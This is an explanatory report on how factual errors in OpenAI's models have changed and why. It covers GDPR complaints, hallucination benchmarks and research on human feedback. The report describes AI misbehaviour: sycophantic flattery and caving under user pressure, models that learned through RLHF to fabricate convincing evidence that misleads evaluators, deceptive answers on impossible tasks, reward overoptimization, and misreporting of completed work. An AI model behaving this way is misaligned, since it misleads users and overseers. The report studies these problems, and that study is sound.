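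In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction wasn't possible. OpenAI said it could block information in response to certain prompts, such as those containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about that person. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered a request to disclose what data it held about the person and where it came from.

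A wrong birthday is hard to correct because a language model has no separate entry for it that someone could edit. OpenAI could train the model on the right date, but Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts can damage its knowledge of similar ones. The model might also still answer wrongly when the question is worded differently. If the model is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was, there may be no single wrong date to remove.

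Blocking is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but it is imprecise. In December 2024, the technology site Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped abruptly whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery. A filter like this stops the false story, but it also blocks accurate information about the mayor and anyone else called Brian Hood.

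The second complaint, which noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, concerned a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model.

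By then, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it no longer described Holmen as a murderer. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT without online search. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model even if ChatGPT no longer displayed it. Search can give the model better text to work from without changing its parameters, so ChatGPT could repeat the story when it answers without searching.

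Progress on the first complaint has been slow. The Austrian authority passed it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which received it in September 2024 and told the news site TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the complaint. noyb filed the Norwegian complaint against OpenAI's American company, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office was not solely responsible for decisions about the product.

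Search is less useful in the Austrian case. If a person's date of birth isn't published anywhere, ChatGPT can't find it, and the only accurate answer it can give is that it doesn't have the date.

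## What do the falling error rates show, and do outside tests agree?

OpenAI reports that its newest models make fewer false statements than its early ones, and outside tests support this. But at least one recent release showed no clear progress in those tests, and much of the latest improvement comes from GPT-6 declining questions that GPT-5.6 would have guessed at. Human feedback is only one possible cause of the improvement, because OpenAI also changed its models' size, data, reasoning and search over the same years.

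### Why the reported reductions can't simply be multiplied

OpenAI reported that errors fell by 26.8% with GPT-5.3 Instant and by a further 52.5% from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. Combined, these reductions would come to 65%, but only if GPT-5.3 Instant had the same error rate in both tests. OpenAI does not give that model's error rate for either test.

The GPT-5 results show how much this can matter, because their actual rates are available. In August 2025, 12.7% of o3's claims were false, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning model. In December, on a changed test, the rates were 1.1% for that same GPT-5 model and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the two relative changes gives a total reduction of 74%, while comparing 12.7% directly with 0.8% gives 94%. The 74% figure is easier to defend because each step compares two models on the same test, but it still assumes that both tests would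 have shown the same proportional changes.

The relative reduction in error rate between two models can change even when the models stay the same. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI published hallucination rates that imply a 66% reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol, then revised them later that day to rates that imply 79%. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect "our best estimate of available model performance".

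Multiplication also compounds any bias in the steps. If users' flags come from the older model's failures, a new model can look better without being more accurate, by 15% in one example from the previous section. If that happened at five releases in a row, the chained figure would be a 56% reduction in errors ($1-0.85^5$) even though accuracy had not changed.

### From difficult test questions to ordinary use

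Even a sound comparison on difficult prompts doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter errors. Suppose that 5% of requests are hard, and a model gets 40% of the hard requests and 2% of the easy ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9%. If a new model halves the errors on hard requests but does no better on easy ones, the overall rate falls to 2.9%. The developer can truthfully report a 50% reduction on its hard test, but users will see only about a quarter fewer errors. The new model's 20% error rate on the hard test is also about seven times its overall rate.

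The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test that uses ordinary conversations instead. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, excluding any with images or other media and any from users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models. It deleted the last reply in each conversation, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used an automatic grader to check for several kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write new last replies in the same way and compared the two sets, so that any distortion from the procedure would affect both models.

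Sol concealed its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often. These results are encouraging and closer to everyday use than anything in the card's hallucination section. But neither is an error rate, since a model that gives a wrong date with no sign of doubt in its reasoning has made a factual error without concealing anything. The category closest to factual error is fabricated facts, for which OpenAI's grader is less precise.

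Low precision matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 contain a fabricated fact. The grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags another 10, so half of its flags are false alarms. If the next model fabricated facts twice as often, flags would rise by only 50%, from 20 to 30.

OpenAI checked the simulation by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a simulated rate of 20 in 100,000 could mean a real rate of about 13 or 30. For several behaviours, the gap was too large to be due to chance. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once. About one in ten behaviours that had not changed could therefore still appear to have changed.

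The simulation also misses mistakes that Sol would have made in its first answer and then built on, because Sol writes only the final reply, after earlier turns written by GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, the contents of OpenAI's system card list a simulation of internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, but none of ChatGPT traffic, so even these indirect measures can't be compared between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

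### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, puts the same questions to models from many developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge, which has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models answer from memory, without tools, and can decline to answer.

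The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, the rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%, although it answered a much smaller share of all the questions wrongly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it at 57% accuracy with a net score of 20, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered 37% of the questions wrongly, and the remaining 6% were partial answers or abstentions. Wrong answers made up 37 of the 43 percentage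 points that weren't correct, which is 86%.

The same arithmetic works for other models. The table covers the original version of the test. "Neither" combines partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 39% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
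| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The rows for Sol and Astra are estimates. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both models' hallucination rates at maximum reasoning effort and reports that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's, but it doesn't give the accuracy figures themselves. The estimates use a net score of 43 for Astra, which Artificial Analysis listed for the next lower effort setting.

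### GPT and its competitors on the same questions

The long-term trend agrees with OpenAI's reports. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked GPT-5.1 second, behind Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. Only those two and Grok 4 had net scores above zero, and even Claude's was below 5. GPT-5.5 reached 20 the following spring, and Astra reached about 43 in September.

That rise was uneven. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have almost the same results, and if anything Sol guessed slightly more. Sol also made only slightly fewer errors in OpenAI's July test on flagged conversations. The roughly 60% reduction that OpenAI reported in August doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since the comparison was with GPT-5.5 Instant. But the AA-Omniscience results give no sign of a large general improvement between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

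Wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions with Sol to 19% with Astra. Right answers rose by about 4 percentage points, and declined or partial answers rose by the other 16. This is an improvement for users, but it reflects only a small gain in knowledge. Astra mainly became much better at detecting when it can't answer a question correctly.

Anthropic's hallucination rates, by contrast, rose over the summer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and gave about 2 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Its net score was unchanged, but its hallucination rate rose by 9 points. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50%, while its score on the test improved by 7. Taken alone, the rate would suggest that both models had become much less reliable.

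Small differences between models tested at different times mean little. In June, The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5, but by September the figure was 63.6%. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had updated several of its tests, including this one, and said that better grading had slightly raised scores. It isn't clear how much of the increase that explains. A 41-point gap, like the one between Sol and Astra in a single article, is too large to dismiss this way.

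In October the company replaced the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out the 600 that had been public and many that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, and the company warns against comparing scores between the two versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. It could in principle favour other OpenAI models, but it has less room to do so when it only has to compare a short answer with a known one.

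On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it is wrong on about 12% of the questions. That is half the share for Fable 5.1 on the older and generally easier set. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4% at medium effort, so at most 4% of its answers can be wrong. But it isn't among the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so it can have answered no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered most of the rest. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible and can check them, but Gemini may be better for someone who can't check.

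Models that know very little can also get a low rate by declining questions. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the old version, 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, which is too few to have learned much about 42 specialist topics.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that developers who tried the model complained of more hallucinations despite its strong benchmark results. Complaints in launch week are weak evidence, but error rates have risen between GPT releases before, with o3 and again with GPT-5.1.

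### Outside studies of earlier generations

AA-Omniscience began too late to cover GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4, but other researchers compared those models by checking the references they gave. This is a useful test because a cited article either exists or doesn't. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had both models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong date. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references were therefore both real and free of such errors, compared with 62% of GPT-4's.

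This supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was more accurate, and the improvement is larger than on OpenAI's own factual questions. But the size of the gain depends on the task. When Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked the two models for references for systematic reviews in medicine, the share of hallucinated references fell only from 40% to 29%. Linardon and colleagues (2025) later found that GPT-4o had invented about a fifth of its references in reviews of mental health research, roughly the share Walters and Wilder had found for GPT-4. This gives no sign of further improvement, but it doesn't prove that progress had stopped, because the topics were different.

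Zhou and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information. The GPT models ranged from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant answer declines or fails to address the question.

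Larger models, and models with more training on instructions and human feedback, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, so when they failed, they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures essentially the same thing, the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's reports, because a model can make fewer errors overall even as this share grows. Some avoidant answers from early models were also not worth keeping. A base model that replies with unrelated text has avoided the question without recognising a gap in its knowledge.

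On this measure, the tendency Zhou and colleagues described was still strong in GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave a wrong answer to 92% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly. Astra is the first GPT model in the table to depart clearly from that tendency.

Answering questions about the news is closer to everyday use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, and 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. The assistants made these errors even though they could search the web.

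The study can't confirm or refute the trend, because it tested each product at only one point in time and collected the answers before GPT-5 came out. The broadcasters' 20% figure is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o answers in which OpenAI's grader found a major error, but this may be a coincidence, since the broadcasters' figure averages four products and covers only news.

### What changed besides the feedback

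The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 is therefore real but uneven. One would have to rule out everything else OpenAI changed before crediting it to human feedback. A few comparisons vary one factor while keeping most others the same.

Size and pretraining have a large effect on how many questions a model can answer. OpenAI released the GPT-5 reasoning models together in three sizes, and they probably had similar feedback. OpenAI found that, without web access, the full model answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly, the mini version 22% and the nano version 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise reports a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among models with public weights. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and its large gain over GPT-4o came entirely from more right answers.

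Size has much less influence on how often a model declines to answer. The full GPT-5 reasoning model declined 5% of the SimpleQA questions, the mini version 52% and the nano version 58%. As a result, both small models gave fewer wrong answers than the large one (26% and 31%, against 40%), even though they answered far fewer questions correctly. The older o4-mini was also small but declined only 1%, so training after pretraining must account for much of the small GPT-5 models' tendency to decline.

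Reasoning has two parts, the training and the time a model spends thinking about each answer. Extra thinking time can be tested on a single model, and it helps little with recalling facts. GPT-5.5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 56% to 57% at the highest setting, and Fable 5.2's rose from 77% to 79% across its top three settings. Astra's net score was a point lower at the second-highest setting than at the third-highest. The effect of training is harder to isolate, but training can help without reliably lowering the error rate. GPT-5's reasoning model made about half as many false claims as its fast model on ChatGPT prompts, but o3, which also had reasoning training, did no better than GPT-4o.

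Search greatly reduces errors. Turning it on cut the share of answers with an error from 12.7% to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and from 12.0% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2's error rate was 31% lower than GPT-5.1's with search but only about 6% lower without it, so most of its advantage came from using the web better. Human feedback could have contributed to this, since OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively, but rewarding a model for finding a known answer would teach the same skill without human judgment.

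The fast GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, makes fewer errors partly because its answers are shorter. On ChatGPT prompts, GPT-4o made about one false claim per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a reduction of 38%. The error rate per claim fell by 26%, and the rest of the reduction comes from gpt-5-main making about a sixth fewer claims.

Instructions in the prompt can also reduce errors without any training. On TruthfulQA, telling GPT-3 to answer only when certain reduced its false answers from 72% to 56%. ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, could have a similar effect. In discussing flattery, OpenAI wrote that system prompts influence a model less than changes to the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI's system prompts are unlikely to explain results like Astra's on AA-Omniscience, because the testers use their own standard prompts.

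Even when human feedback plays a part in training, people don't supply all of the rewards. OpenAI rewarded its GPT-5 reasoning model for admitting that a task was impossible, and nobody had to judge whether an answer was true because OpenAI had made the task impossible itself. The training worked best on the kind of problem it had covered. On coding tasks with such a built-in obstacle, the share of deceptive answers fell from 47% for o3 to 17%. On AbstentionBench, a public test with a wider range of unanswerable questions, the share that the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

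The first part of the decline is clearly due to human feedback. When OpenAI compared versions of the same model, for both GPT-3 and GPT-4, feedback greatly reduced false answers to questions about misconceptions. No published experiment isolates its effect in GPT-5 or GPT-6. The closest comparison is the October 2025 update to the fast GPT-5 model, which presumably left the pretraining unchanged. After that update, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 3 points.

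About 4 points of the latest 20-point improvement, from Sol to Astra, look like added knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining. The other 16 reflect the model declining to answer more often, which it could have learned from people's judgments or from automatic rewards. Human feedback might therefore explain anything from very little to about four fifths of the improvement. Across the whole period, its share was probably largest when OpenAI first turned a base model into an assistant, and smaller once the gains depended on bigger models, better search and rewards that a program could check.

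## When does human feedback teach a model to be wrong?

Human feedback can make a model less accurate, because training rewards answers that raters approve of, including some false ones. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. But if raters consistently favour a certain kind of false answer, such as one that sounds confident or agrees with the user, training makes such answers more common, and more ratings of the same sort won't correct the problem.

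### Disagreement and shared mistakes

InstructGPT's labellers had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without screening them, and its members agreed 77% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have made labellers more consistent.

Suppose each labeller independently picks the better of two answers with probability $a$. Two labellers then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which is 73% when $a$ is about 84%. On that assumption, a single labeller picks the worse answer in about one comparison in six. A majority vote of five would pick it 3% of the time, but OpenAI collected only one labeller's judgment for most comparisons.

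A majority vote among labellers improves accuracy only when each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong. If a false answer is so convincing that each labeller has a 40% chance of picking the true one, a majority of five picks the true one only 32% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that labellers are accurate, because they may all have missed the same error.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for mistakes that raters share. They had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly machine-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. In the footbridge example,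 a similar dislike of "I don't know" made wrong dates more common, though the study counted all refusals, not only admissions of ignorance.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked a sample of the texts themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not a neutral standard, but their bias would probably have to be strong to produce opposite trends in the same texts.

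More assertive texts got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, or good answers may come across as more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is even weaker. Llama 2, which had RLHF on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating, but it also differed from them in other ways.

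### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%. GPT-4 was the least affected by such suggestions.

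To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, more in line with the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features in all. They then fitted a model much like Bradley-Terry, except that the score is a sum of these features:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\phi_i\Big).$$

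Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $w_i$ is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. The model correctly predicted 71% of choices in comparisons outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so these raters were far from simply rewarding agreement. But training can magnify a small preference, in the same way that it probably made GPT-4 overconfident.

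The same researchers also compared true answers with agreeable false ones. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then had the reward model for Claude 2 score different replies. A convincing reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

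These contests were deliberately tough. Another reward model picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was probably far more persuasive than anything an ordinary user would see. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconception themselves, and a user who does may be even more likely to reward agreement.

Some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so feedback is not its only source. During that stage, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. They argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it during training, and this one did not.

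*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced when one kind of sycophancy begins by testing 13 versions of models from five families, at stages from the base model to the finished release. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. That training included supervised fine-tuning, so preference comparisons can't be the only cause. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with later training gave up well-supported answers as often as poorly supported ones. More knowledge would therefore not be enough to stop a model from switching to a wrong answer under pressure.

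### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

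A useful extra signal can teach a model to flatter users if it carries too much weight. Suppose the main signal gives an honest correction 1 point and flattering agreement 0, while users' ratings give the correction 0 and the agreement 2. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the correction scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. At 35%, the agreement scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test with the thumbs ratings removed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

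OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on fixed test sets, but none of the sets used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences between answers, so it probably shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response.

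By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination as grounds for blocking a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives a factual error rate, so the episode is good evidence that user ratings can favour agreement but doesn't show how many false statements the update added.

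OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better. This test may overstate the improvement, since OpenAI had trained the models against a similar score. More convincing evidence comes from a preliminary measurement on real ChatGPT traffic, in which sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. So developers can train away much of this behaviour once they measure it directly.

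Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three forms of sycophancy that produce very similar text but have clearly different patterns of activity inside the model. A single score can hide these differences, and a fix for one form may leave the others in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy hasn't checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

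Users kept pressing OpenAI after the fix. According to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the company later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

### Errors that convince the rater

Labellers can also approve a false answer because its errors are hard to spot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, warned that training encourages models to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that a good score from the same labellers who supplied the training data would not reveal this.

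Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For reading tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming problems, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

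The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In all three experiments, RLHF barely increased the share of correct answers, but evaluators approved a larger share of the answers.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
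|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming, a relative increase of at least 50% in each case. In the first experiment, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

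Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The faulty programs became harder to read, and many passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Training makes responses that win approval more likely, so it can produce these changes without any intention to deceive.

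The most obvious objection is the three-minute time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of that in the time allowed, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Professional labellers may have much longer, but people who rate chatbots for free probably spend less. Wen and colleagues did not test how the results change with more time or more skilled evaluators.

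The programming result also depends less on human feedback than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

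A control experiment supports the researchers' explanation. When they rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. So the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a model like GPT-6.

### Pushing the score too far

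Even if raters never made a mistake, the reward model would be an imperfect copy of their judgment. Training for a higher score improves answers at first, but later it increasingly produces answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters, because such an experiment would have required people to rate a huge number of answers. They treated the model's scores as the true quality of each answer. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

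They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence used in RLHF's penalty. When they chose the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The starting model scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation raises the true score at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the reward model's faults lower it later. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) Both constants depend on the method and the reward model.

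With best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score sees continued improvement.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which makes the curve easy to calculate. The table uses made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$.

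| Number of answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak in this example is at about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held at 60,000.

Answer length shows how training against a reward model can start to make answers worse. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score length highly. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length no longer helps and may do harm. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

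More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early and did not give a better true score at the same distance from the starting model. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

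Collecting fresh comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true score. Going from one round to four adds about $1.4\beta d$, and gaining that much again requires going from four rounds to sixteen.

Methods that do without a reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality. The benefit of additional feedback is also hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the number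 of comparisons.

These experiments defined the large reward model's scores as correct, so the curves leave out human raters' own mistakes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval from human raters rose while accuracy hardly changed. A developer who stops training when raters' approval is highest could therefore still have trained past the point where accuracy is highest.

### Helping the raters

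If raters approve errors because they can't find them, one remedy is to help them find errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out faults in answers, mainly in code. This training also used RLHF, which could have produced critiques that merely sounded convincing. To prevent that, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one before ranking critiques of the code, so the contractors knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention.

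CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that a task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library, so more time alone would not have solved the problem.

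Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. But human raters had already caught all the natural errors in the test, so it leaves out those that people overlook, which are the most likely to be rewarded in training.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited reviews were far more thorough than reviews people wrote alone. They had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques, but still more than reviews by people alone.

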